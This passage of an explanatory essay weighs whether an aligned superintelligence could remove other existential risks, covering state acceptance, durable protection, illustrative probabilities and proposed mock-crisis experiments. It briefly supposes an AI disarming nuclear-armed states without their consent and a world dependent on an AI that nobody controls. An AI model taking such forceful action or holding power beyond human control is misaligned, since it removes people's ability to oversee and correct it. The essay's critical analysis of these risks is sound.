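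McAleese defines an aligned superintelligence as one that could do all this, but a developer can't learn from his definition how likely she is to build one. Even an AI that knew how to intercept missiles would need factories, materials and time to make the interceptors. Its protection would also have to last, even if other people later built superintelligences with different goals.

Getting governments to adopt the AI is a harder problem. If it only gives advice, leaders can ignore it, as many governments did with early warnings about Covid. If it can disarm nuclear-armed states without their consent, those states have a strong reason to attack before it's ready. They might accept its protection if they all trusted it, but they would first have to agree on what its goals should be and who could change them.

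One government might instead use superintelligence to dominate the others. Rendall and colleagues say this could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Wars between states might end, but everyone would depend on whoever controlled the AI, or on the AI itself if nobody did. A permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, so removing the other risks this way might create a new one.

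Some invented numbers show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose developers build a superintelligence that doesn't cause a catastrophe and has a 90% chance of being powerful enough to remove every other risk. Suppose also that, if it is powerful enough, there's a 50% chance that the nuclear-armed states accept it, and if they do, a 70% chance that its protection lasts. The chance that all three conditions hold is about 32%. If the AI removed no risk otherwise, it would reduce the 9% background risk in Ord's estimates by less than three percentage points.

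No current experiment can show whether those percentages should be higher or lower. No superintelligence exists to test, and a model's behaviour in a game is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. Experiments on players who have no real weapons also cannot measure a government's willingness to give up its own.

Researchers could still test some smaller claims. They could give AI advisers to some teams of former officials in mock crises but not to others, and see which teams avoided war more often. Jensen and colleagues call for studies like this, in which people and models work together. If the teams with AI did better, that would be a good reason to use similar advisers in real crises, though a government could do that without building a superintelligence.
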